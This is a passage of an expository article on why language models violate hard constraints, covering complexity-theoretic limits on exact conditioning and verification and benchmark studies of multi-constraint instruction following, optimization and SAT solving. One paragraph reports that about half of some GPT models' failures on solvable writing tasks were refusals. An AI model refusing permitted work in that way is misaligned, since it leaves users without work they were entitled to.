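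Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. A model that copies a randomly chosen training document also makes no errors if the training documents are error-free. Its δ is large because it gives no probability to valid outputs absent from the training data.

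### Avoiding invalid outputs and covering the valid ones

The copying model never produces anything new. Computer scientists study the conflict between correctness and coverage in a setting called generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this setting, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the valid outputs for some task. An opponent picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, an algorithm must produce a string from the language that the opponent has not yet shown. The algorithm succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

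According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But for some collections, their algorithm's outputs made up a vanishing fraction of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers at least half of the valid strings in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent's examples may use up the rest.

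Covering every valid output is harder. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of other work, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces some invalid outputs or misses some valid ones. The half-coverage result shows that the losses need not be extreme.

Panigrahi and colleagues (July 2026) allow mistakes to continue forever but limit their rate. The hallucination rate is the long-run share of steps at which the algorithm's output is wrong. A rate of zero still permits infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough. For example, an algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 20 in its first million outputs.

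Some collections provably allow an algorithm to reach a mistake rate of zero but not to stop making mistakes altogether. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is also a collection for which β is the lowest achievable rate. In the most extreme case, there is a collection for which the opponent can prevent any algorithm from producing even one correct string.

Accepting more errors does not always increase coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can stop making mistakes while covering a vanishing fraction of the language, but no algorithm can cover more, whatever its hallucination rate. More generally, for any coverage α up to one half and any hallucination rate β above zero, they find a collection on which an algorithm can achieve both, but no algorithm can cover more than α, whatever its hallucination rate, or hallucinate at a rate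 below β, whatever its coverage.

An algorithm can also achieve a low error rate by repeating correct outputs. If it produces one correct string 99 times and one wrong string once, its error rate is 1 percent, although half of its distinct outputs are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues prove a similar hierarchy of error rates for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat an output.

These results have little bearing on file formats and circuits. The new impossibility results require uncountable collections. Every schema, grammar or program is a finite text, and finite texts can be numbered, so the specifications engineers could ever write form a countable collection, to which the older, positive theorem applies. That theorem offers little practical assurance, because it sets no common limit on how many mistakes the algorithm makes before it stops making them, and it doesn't require any sign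 that the mistakes have ended. The algorithm in these theorems also has to infer what is valid from examples, whereas an engineer can supply the schema.

### Completion probability and exact conditioning

More training data would fix the supplier codes, but some tasks stay hard with any amount of data. Kalai and colleagues apply their bound to a model asked to decrypt messages without the key. In their example, there are 2¹²⁸ possible messages, and the model's probabilities separate true decryptions from false ones with a score of only 1 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). If the model is calibrated, it gives wrong decryptions at least 99 percent of the time. The obstacle is computation, since anyone with the key could decrypt the messages at once.

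Computation is also an obstacle, even when the model's probabilities and the specification are fully known. Exact conditioning means generating only valid outputs, in the same relative proportions as the model gives them. It requires the completion probability h at every step, which is the probability that the model will end with a valid output if it continues from the text so far. Before the first token, h is 1 minus the violation rate.

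Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, call this quantity the survival probability and give the exact rule for choosing the next token. If s is the text so far and v is a possible next token, then

P(v | s, valid ending) = P(v | s) × h(s followed by v) / h(s)

The numerator, P(v | s) × h(s followed by v), is the probability of choosing v and then finishing validly. Dividing it by h(s), the probability of finishing validly by any route, gives the probability of choosing v given that the output finishes validly.

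In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1. After "b" it continues with "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. So h, the probability of finishing with a valid output, is 0.1 after "a", 0.01 after "b", and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064 at the start. Under exact conditioning, the output begins with "a" with probability 0.06/0.064, or about 94 percent, and with "b" about 6 percent of the time. Only blocking invalid tokens would leave "b" at 40 percent, because both letters can begin a valid output.

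h is easy to compute when there are only two valid outputs. A real model with a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens, and the completion probability is a sum over all the valid ones. The question is whether a faster method can always replace this sum.

### From a logic puzzle to the most probable output

Pachet and Roy proved in April 2026 that a shortcut for every model would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Their proof starts from satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula has variables that can be true (1) or false (0), grouped into clauses, and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Take a formula with three variables and three clauses:

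(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃) and (not v₂ or not v₃)

Of the eight possible assignments, only 010 and 101 satisfy the formula. Trying all eight is easy, but each added variable doubles the number of assignments. Checking one proposed assignment stays fast. The class NP consists of problems like this, whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

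Pachet and Roy turn any such formula into a language model. For the example, the model works as follows:

1. It writes three digits, choosing 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each time. Every assignment has probability 1/8.
2. It evaluates the formula on those digits. If they satisfy it, the model ends the output with probability 1.
3. If they do not, the model adds one of two filler tokens, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends.

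The two satisfying assignments lead to outputs with probability 1/8 each. Each of the other six leads to two outputs, each with probability 1/16. The most probable output therefore contains a satisfying assignment if one exists. If none exists, every output has probability 1/16 and contains a filler token. A fast method for finding the most probable output of any model could therefore be used to determine, from the fourth token, whether the formula has a solution. This makes finding the most probable output NP-hard, even though each next-token probability in this model is easy to compute.

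The problem stays hard even if the user fixes which tokens may appear at each position. Requiring the fourth token to be the end marker excludes outputs with filler tokens, and then an allowed output has positive probability only if the formula has a solution.

The same model links exact conditioning to counting. Suppose the only constraint is that the output have exactly four tokens, including the end marker. The total probability of such outputs is 2/8, the number of satisfying assignments divided by the number of all assignments. Exact conditioning divides the probabilities of valid outputs by this total, called the normalizing constant, so that they add up to 1. The constant equals the completion probability at the start. For a formula with m variables, multiplying the constant by 2ᵐ gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether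 any exist.

A fixed length is one of the simplest constraints, and a checker for it only has to count tokens. Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines of poetry with a required number of syllables by considering the case where every token has one syllable. They also extend it to filling a gap in a document whose ending is fixed.

The model in the proof uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which softmax cannot produce, but the proof still works if the forbidden tokens have sufficiently tiny probabilities. The total is then so close to the true value that rounding recovers the count. A more serious limitation is that the proof does not show whether a trained model ever behaves like one designed around a difficult formula.

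Exact conditioning is easy in some cases. If the constraint is a required beginning, the model can start from that text. Exact conditioning is also easy for some older models, which predict the next symbol from a limited summary of the past, such as the last symbol. If such a model has 50 possible summaries and a program with 10 internal states can check the constraint, there are only 500 combinations to track, and a step-by-step calculation gives every completion probability. In a general language model, the next token can depend on the whole text so far, so there is no such short list of combinations.

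Finding one valid output is a different task from sampling valid outputs in the right proportions. Consider formulas in which every clause has the form "this variable or that one", without any "not". Setting every variable to true satisfies such a formula. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of these formulas is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If a language model is built from such a formula in Pachet and Roy's way, a valid output is easy to write down, but the normalizing constant is #P-hard to compute.

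The proportions may not matter to an engineer who needs one correct circuit. They matter more to someone who generates a thousand test records and wants them to vary as the model's own valid records would. Theorems about exact conditioning concern these proportions, so they are poor evidence that a system cannot produce valid files.

### Deciding whether circuits and programs agree

For some specifications, checking whether an output is valid is also hard. A circuit is easy to compare with a 16-row truth table, but engineers often specify the desired behavior with another circuit, whose truth table may have too many rows for any computer to list. Checking the output then requires determining whether the two circuits are equivalent.

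A single input on which two circuits' outputs disagree, like 1101 for the faulty four-input circuit, proves that the circuits differ, and anyone can check it by running both. As far as anyone knows, there is in general no comparably short proof that two circuits agree on every input. Problems in which a "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof form the class coNP. Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it.

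Testing whether two circuits are equivalent is at least as hard as SAT. Any formula can be written as a circuit with one gate for each "and", "or" and "not". This circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast test for equivalence could therefore be used to solve SAT quickly.

Program equivalence is undecidable for ordinary programming languages, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program, we can write one program that runs it, ignores its result and outputs 0, and another that outputs 0 immediately. These two are equivalent exactly when the original program stops, so a procedure that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether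 any program stops. Particular pairs of programs can still be proved equivalent, and limits on memory or running time can make the general question decidable.

Proving something about a language model itself, for example that no prompt leads it to produce an invalid file, is probably even harder than checking its outputs. The evidence comes from theorems about simplified versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers that read a string and either accept or reject it. In these transformers, each attention step selects a single earlier or later position instead of blending many.

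They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, which here is the description of the network. The results also hold when the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does.

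The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10⁷⁷ for N = 8. The shortest string that such a transformer accepts can be too long for any search by testing to reach.

The difficulty depends on the assumptions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that the question is undecidable for a more powerful family of transformers, so no fully automatic method can always answer it correctly. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, but it remains hard. Deployed models have such a limit, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. These results don't rule out proving a useful property of a particular network, especially one designed with the proof in mind.

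### The refuted hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best method for SAT has to be. For more than two decades, many theorists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In 3-SAT, each clause has three variables or their negations. A stronger version of the hypothesis said that SAT with longer clauses needs close to the time it takes to try every assignment.

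Both are false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation found by one of its models. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post from that week, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n × log log n / √(log n) instead of n. The algorithm works for any fixed clause length and counts solutions as well as detecting them. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another algorithm that also counts solutions. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on October 16 without human input. Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By late November there was also a simpler refutation, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

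Before October, the hypothesis and Pachet and Roy's construction would have together implied a stronger result, that finding the most probable output of n tokens takes time exponential in n for some models. This would have followed because the construction's outputs are only one or two tokens longer than the number of variables. The argument no longer works because the hypothesis can no longer be assumed. For models built from formulas with a fixed clause length, the new algorithms even compute the normalizing constant for outputs of fixed length in less than exponential time.

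The hardness results themselves do not depend on the hypothesis. The table shows what must be assumed for each result to rule out a polynomial-time method that solves every case. P ≠ NP is the unproved but widely believed statement that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time.

| Question | Difficulty | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model's most probable output? | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
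| What is the total probability of outputs of a given length? | #P-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Are two circuits equivalent? | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Are two programs equivalent? | Undecidable | None |
| Does a fixed-precision transformer accept any string? | EXPSPACE-complete | None |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, but its failure does not refute P ≠ NP, because the new running times are still far above polynomial. The result has even less practical effect. If constant factors are ignored and logarithms are to base 2, the new exponent is three quarters of n when n is 2⁶⁴, and falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates, from the parameters in OpenAI's paper, that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

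### Ordinary instances and models with tools

A worst-case theorem means no efficient method handles every instance, but most instances may still be easy. Universities produce valid timetables every term, although timetabling in general is NP-hard. Pachet and Roy's link between their results and miscounted syllables is therefore loose. Writing one line of twelve syllables is not a hard problem and does not require computing a normalizing constant. A model that gets the count wrong has more likely failed at an easy task, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK.

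Exact conditioning can also take little computation. With a checker, a program can draw complete outputs from the model until one passes. Pachet and Roy list this method, rejection sampling, among the approximate ones, but if it runs until an output passes, it produces valid outputs in exactly the right proportions. The average number of draws is 1/h, where h is the completion probability at the start. A model with a violation rate of 10 percent needs about 1.1 draws per valid output, and the "a" and "ba" example needs about 16. For a model built from a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, the hardness of exact conditioning appears as an average of 2¹⁰⁰ draws.

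Connecting a model to other programs changes which theorems apply. Kalai and colleagues' bound and the positivity of softmax concern only the model's own probabilities, so they don't limit a system that looks up supplier codes in a database or withholds an output that fails a check. Computational hardness still limits such a system, because it also applies to the database program and the checker.

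A checker can avoid approving anything false even when the problem is undecidable. For example, a checker for program equivalence can answer "equivalent", "different" or "not settled", and be right whenever it gives one of the first two answers. Turing's theorem implies only that some pairs of programs must remain unsettled. How often that happens depends on the programs people submit, and a language model can help reduce it by writing proofs of equivalence. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but once the model has written one in a formal language, a simple program can check it line by line in time roughly proportional to its length.

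## Controlled tests of models working without a checker

Worst-case theorems do not show how often a trained model breaks a rule on an ordinary task. Researchers estimate this by giving a model the full specification and running a checker on its first finished output. The model gets no feedback from the checker and no second try, so the share of outputs that fail estimates the violation rate for that mix of tasks. Nearly all the models in these studies already have stronger successors, and the patterns in the results will probably hold for longer than the scores.

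### Up to twelve instructions at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks, each with 1 to 12 hard constraints drawn from 36 types. In one task with four constraints, the model must write an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program screened out contradictory combinations, except in 444 tasks that Vasileva deliberately made impossible. No response passed any of those 444 tasks, which is some evidence that the scoring works.

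Extra constraints hurt in two ways. Each constraint became harder to meet, with the average pass rate falling from about 71 percent for a constraint on its own to 41 percent for one among eight. A simple formula describes the decline for k constraints:

pass rate per constraint ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Vasileva fitted it to tasks with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for tasks with 9 to 12 were off by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The second effect was much larger. Models met every constraint on 5.7 percent of tasks with eight constraints and on fewer than 2 percent of tasks with eleven. The success rate fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other 12 models.

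Compliance depended heavily on the type of constraint. Models avoided a single forbidden word 87 percent of the time even among eight or more constraints, because doing so takes one decision whenever the word comes up. Rules about structure, such as an exact number of sentences, require a running count, and compliance with them fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about wording. Many failures were near misses. When no word could appear twice, responses scored 78.6 percent with partial credit, but only 28.4 percent of them passed.

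Test conditions explain part of the low scores. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable tasks were refusals. A refusal counts as a violation here, but a user can see it at once, unlike a miscounted sentence.

The checkers also made mistakes. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types, Vasileva found that about 10 percent of the 55,962 recorded failures were questionable. In the most common kind, a model followed the rule in its answer but broke it in an added comment, for example by writing an essay without the letter "j" and then adding a note about this that contained a "j". The later version scores only the text between two answer tags, which removes most such cases. The checkers also passed faulty responses.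 Of the responses that passed a rule requiring blocks of computer code, 82 percent contained empty blocks, because the specification didn't say that a block must contain something.

### Do failures multiply?

If a model met each of eight constraints independently with probability 0.41, it would meet all eight about 0.08 percent of the time (0.41⁸). The observed rate is roughly 70 times higher, yet Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent and the joint success rate as approximately the product of the individual rates.

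Much of the conflict comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Their average is 50 percent, and 0.5⁸ is 0.4 percent. But the first model would pass 43 percent of the eight-constraint tasks and the second almost none, for an average of 21.5 percent. The power has to be taken for each model first and averaged afterward. Vasileva's results for eight constraints allow this calculation:

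| Model | Pass rate per constraint | Eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| The other 11 models | 12.1% to 45.9% | 0.2% or less |
| Average of all 15 | 41% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of the predicted successes. But the predicted 1.5 percent is still well below the observed 5.7 percent, so successes must also cluster within each model's results. On tasks with six constraints, for example, GPT-5.5 met each constraint 85.8 percent of the time. If those results were independent, it would have passed 40 percent of the tasks, but it passed at least half.

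Several things could cause the clustering. Some tasks happen to combine easy constraints. Some constraints depend on the same feature of the text, so a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the first letters of the sentences. Failures on such pairs have a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always fail together. Three models also often left out the answer tags, so the checker scored their working notes and every constraint tended to fail at once.

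The average correlation over all pairs was only 0.067, which is why Vasileva calls the failures nearly independent. But even small correlations add up over eight constraints. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of dependence, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the chance of meeting all eight from 0.08 percent to about 0.5 percent. Vasileva's comparison with independence is hard to interpret because success is 26 points higher than independence predicts even on tasks with a single constraint, which have no second result to correlate with.

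*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fewer constraints. Each of its 1,245 program-checked tasks is a conversation in which a user states one to three constraints at different points, such as using certain keywords a given number of times. The model's last response must meet them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4 percent. On average, models passed 33.4 percent of tasks with one constraint, 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. If models met each constraint independently at the one-constraint rate, they would pass 3.7 percent of tasks with three (0.334 cubed).

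The success rate still falls geometrically, with each added constraint leaving about 61 percent of the previous rate. Models meet an individual constraint only 33 to 40 percent of the time, so a response that has met one constraint is much more likely than average to meet the next. Differences between models and tasks probably explain most of this, and the way Xu and colleagues chose their tasks may explain some. They kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, solved it at least once in eight tries. This filter ensures that a valid output exists, but it probably removes more of the hard three-constraint combinations than of the hard single constraints. The success rate could therefore fall more steeply on unfiltered requests.

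In conversations of four to ten user turns, models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last, so forgetting does not seem to be the problem at these lengths. Reasoning before answering helped much more than increasing model size. It raised the score of one open-weight model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, while going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

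Asking a model to plan or to revise its work had less effect in Vasileva's tests. Telling it to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its own answer added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each task and counted the task as passed if any attempt was valid. This added at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, they would have added 51 to 54, but a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Vasileva concludes that the main remedy is to make models meet each constraint more reliably, which is a matter for training.

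Engineers can use the multiplication rule as a rough warning about long lists of requirements, but to get a usable violation rate they have to count how many whole outputs break at least one constraint. If each of eight constraints is met 41 percent of the time on average, the share of outputs that meet all eight could be anywhere from 0 to 41 percent.

### Schedules, routes and warehouses

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 business problems, 20 from each of ten areas, rather than artificial constraints such as word counts and banned letters. In the facility location problems, a company must decide which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. Every customer's demand must be met in full, no warehouse can exceed its capacity, and no customer can be too far from its warehouse. There may also be logical rules, such as that opening one warehouse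 requires opening another. Keeping total cost as low as possible is a preference rather than a requirement.

Each model had to return a complete plan as structured data in a single response, without a solver. A "feasible" plan is a valid one. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, had already found the best plan for each problem and proved it optimal, so every problem had a feasible plan.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the six models, with 65.0 percent of its plans feasible, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worst, with 44.5 percent. The feasible plans averaged 89 to 96 percent of the optimum, depending on the model, so the models did much better on the preference than on the constraints. The quality scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because they leave out every problem on which the model broke a rule, and those are probably the harder ones. Tso and colleagues also point out that for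 many problems of this kind, getting within 5 or 10 percent of the optimum is easy once a feasible plan exists. Only 30.5 percent of GPT-5.2-pro's plans were both feasible and within 0.1 percent of the optimum.

| Problem area | Feasible, average of six models | Lowest and highest model | Feasible and optimal, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 65% to 100% | 0.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 65% to 95% | 56.7% |
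| Order fulfillment | 79.2% | 70% to 90% | 10.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 60% to 95% | 34.2% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 55% to 85% | 42.5% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 65% to 70% | 10.0% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 10% to 80% | 0.0% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 5% to 70% | 14.2% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 0% to 25% | 2.5% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% to 5% | 0.0% |

The 0.8 percent for crew assignment is one feasible plan in 120 attempts. These problems ask for the hours each worker spends on each task, subject to rules on coverage, qualifications and balanced workloads. Any one rule is easy to satisfy, but changing a worker's hours to fix one can break another. Models did far better in production planning, where the constraints interact less. But interaction may not be the whole explanation. Tso and colleagues list misunderstood rules about durations and references to entities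 not in the problem among the systematic errors. Since all six models failed at nearly every crew assignment problem, the wording of those problems is also worth checking.

Models with similar overall rates had very different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 produced feasible routes for 80 percent of the vehicle routing problems and Claude Opus 4.6 for 10 percent, although their overall rates were 64 and 49 percent. One problem changes a model's rate in an area by 5 percentage points, so only large gaps like this one mean much. The benchmark also counts technical errors and unreadable responses as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 of these, and excluding them would raise its overall rate to about 52 percent.

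Giving partial credit can hide most of these failures. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) scored small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on the share of individual constraints they met when setting the output of generators in a power grid. Nearly all scored between 55 and 60 percent, which suggests partial competence. But on a grid with 14 connection points, one model kept every generator and 98.7 percent of voltages within their limits, yet satisfied the power flow equations at only 7.5 percent of the points, so almost none of its plans could have been valid. A model can respect an upper and lower limit by choosing a number between them, but satisfying the flow equations requires calculation.

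### Deciding whether a formula has a solution

Many scheduling and packing problems can be rewritten as SAT formulas, so researchers can test models on the constraints alone, without the business details. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) asked 12 models to decide whether 3-SAT formulas had a solution and to give one if they did. Ordinary accuracy was misleading because most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Random formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with many more than about 4.26 nearly always have none, so these models scored close to 100% on the first group and close to zero on the second.

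The researchers then built pairs of formulas. They took a formula with no solution and made one small edit that gave it a solution, such as negating a variable in one clause or deleting a clause. A pair counted as correct only if the model judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets 50 percent of individual formulas right but no pairs, and random guessing gets 25 percent of pairs. GPT-5 judged 79 percent of pairs correctly at 25 variables, where models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20 percent. At 50 variables GPT-5 scored 35 percent, but only about a fifth of its runs finished, so that figure is weak evidence. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, a version with two variables per clause that a fast method can solve.

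The bias toward "satisfiable" fits the fact that a solution is easier to check than the absence of one. This bias is a practical problem for exact work because a model that rarely detects contradictions will generate outputs for specifications that no output can satisfy.

Formulas that are hard for a conventional solver need not be hard for a language model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, showed this with formulas built from networks of points and links. Each link is a true-or-false variable, and a rule at each point sets whether the number of true links touching it must be odd or even. Every link touches two points, so adding the counts at all the points includes each true link twice, and the total is even. If an odd number of points must have odd counts, the total would have to be odd, so the formula has no solution.

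A person who sees this argument can settle any such formula in a line. Standard solvers combine clauses step by step and do not use it. They can need exponentially many steps on a densely interconnected network, but not on one shaped like a ladder. At the largest size in Verma's tests, about 60 variables, a solver ran into 51 times as many dead ends on the interconnected networks, although the two kinds of formula had nearly the same number of clauses per variable. The table shows how often three models gave the correct verdict, "unsatisfiable", on these formulas and on random ones that the solver found easier still:

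| Model | Interconnected network (hard for solver) | Ladder (easy for solver) | Random, many clauses (easiest for solver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% | 2% |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did much worse, so the pooled difference of 1.7 points, like the earlier average, doesn't describe any of them. Verma also took a set of well-known formulas about fitting pigeons into too few holes, renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 7 percent. Llama 4 had already gotten nearly all of the original formulas wrong, and its accuracy hardly changed.

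These results cover only the verdict, and a model can reach the right verdict without a valid argument. Some of the gaps may reflect how readily each model answers "unsatisfiable" to a certain kind of text. Still, Verma's data give good reason not to predict where these models will fail from how hard a problem is for a solver. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle a hospital's rosters needs to test it on such rosters, preferably with the same problem written in several ways.

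### Long outputs

Success probabilities multiply over the steps of a long task just as they do over tokens. If steps are independent, each succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs an error, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, which is about 37 percent for 1,000 steps at 99.9 percent each. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which the success rate falls to s:

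H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 99.999% | 99% | about 69,000 |

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from this arithmetic than the many people who cite it as proof that language models cannot handle long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

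The formula depends on both of its assumptions. Without them, an average accuracy of 99.9 percent per step is compatible with almost any success rate over 1,000 steps. If one output in 1,000 is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, 99.9 percent of outputs succeed. If every output is wrong at the same single step and right at all the others, the average is still 99.9 percent, but no outputs succeed.

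Sinha and colleagues tested how models' accuracy changes over many turns. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

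Accuracy on each new turn also fell as the conversation continued. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the more often the model got the next addition wrong, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is plausibly because a model trained to produce likely continuations will follow a series of mistakes with another mistake. On tasks like this, if p is the accuracy of the first step, pᵗ overestimates the chance of getting all t steps right.

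Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one response. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six. If every step had the same chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

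Reasoning also weakens the assumption that nothing repairs an error. A model can draft a timetable, detect a double booking and correct it before writing the final version. It has to make the correction by then because, in plain generation, a token written to the output file stays there.

Another approach is to split a long task into single steps and give each to a fresh copy of the model, which sees only the current position and none of the earlier mistakes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this on two puzzles, with the winning strategy in the instructions. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

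Voting can make single steps far more reliable. Suppose each call to the model independently gives the right move with probability 0.92 and otherwise gives the same wrong move. Asking until one move leads by three votes cuts the error rate from 8 percent to about 1 in 1,500, and a lead of five cuts it to about 1 in 200,000. With a lead of five, all 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle would succeed about 98 percent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate no higher than 8 percent on any move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. According to Pushkin and Abbé, this is why Meyerson and colleagues had a major success with splitting and voting on the Tower of Hanoi in 2025.

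In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more pieces on each side. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the right move has probability 0.4, it wins only 23 percent of votes that require a lead of three, and 12 percent of those that require a lead of five. A fresh copy of the model also cannot detect an earlier copy's mistake, so one bad move ruins the rest of the solution. Different models made frequent errors on different moves, which suggests that mixing models might help.

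In Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, the model first proposes the next move several times. If its answers differ, it plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the next move is decided by a vote among these plans. Planning ahead can show the model that a plausible move leads to a dead end. With LEAD, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, while single-step splitting failed beyond 11 pieces (143 moves). But LEAD accepts a move without planning ahead when all the first answers agree, so it would not catch an error the model makes every time.

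### What a ban on tools leaves out

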